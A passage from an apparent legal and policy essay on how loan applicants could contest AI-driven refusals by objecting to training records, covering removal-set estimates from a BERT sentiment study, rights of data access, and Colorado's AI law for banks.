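Relabelling B reverses the refusal but deleting B doesn't, so the outcome for the loan applicant depends on the kind of objection they raise. They will get the loan if they show that B repaid and a clerk recorded the default by mistake, but if they show only that B's default is irrelevant, perhaps because B was the victim of a fraud, they will still be refused, even if the lender agrees.

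The same can happen with a trained model, because a removal set is only an estimate until someone retrains the model without it. When Yang and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets using BERT embeddings, their algorithm proposed a set for 90% of the test tweets, but retraining without the set changed the label for only 68% of all test tweets. For about a quarter of the proposed sets, then, a person could have successfully objected to the examples and still received the same decision. A bank that accepts such objections would need to retrain the model and rerun the decision before promising a different result.

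Existing rights to correct data are poorly suited to this kind of dispute. The judgment in CK's case describes the right of access as a way for people to check that data about them are correct. B can use it to find and correct a false default, but may not know that the mistake is the reason a stranger was refused a loan. The stranger has a motive to find the mistake but no right to inspect B's record. They could still raise it when contesting the refusal, and a court or authority could examine the record for them, although the judgment doesn't deal with errors in training data.

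Colorado's new law raises a similar question. From 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Taken literally, "all the data" behind a nearest-neighbour decision would include the records of B, A and C, and in a sense the whole file, since the classifier has to search it. Lawmakers probably meant the customer's own data, though this is a guess.

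Even with full access, an applicant who accepts that B's record is accurate must give the bank a reason to disregard it, such as that B defaulted because B's employer closed. The same reason would help every other applicant who has B as a neighbour and works somewhere else. To treat them alike, the bank would need a general rule about when a past default counts.
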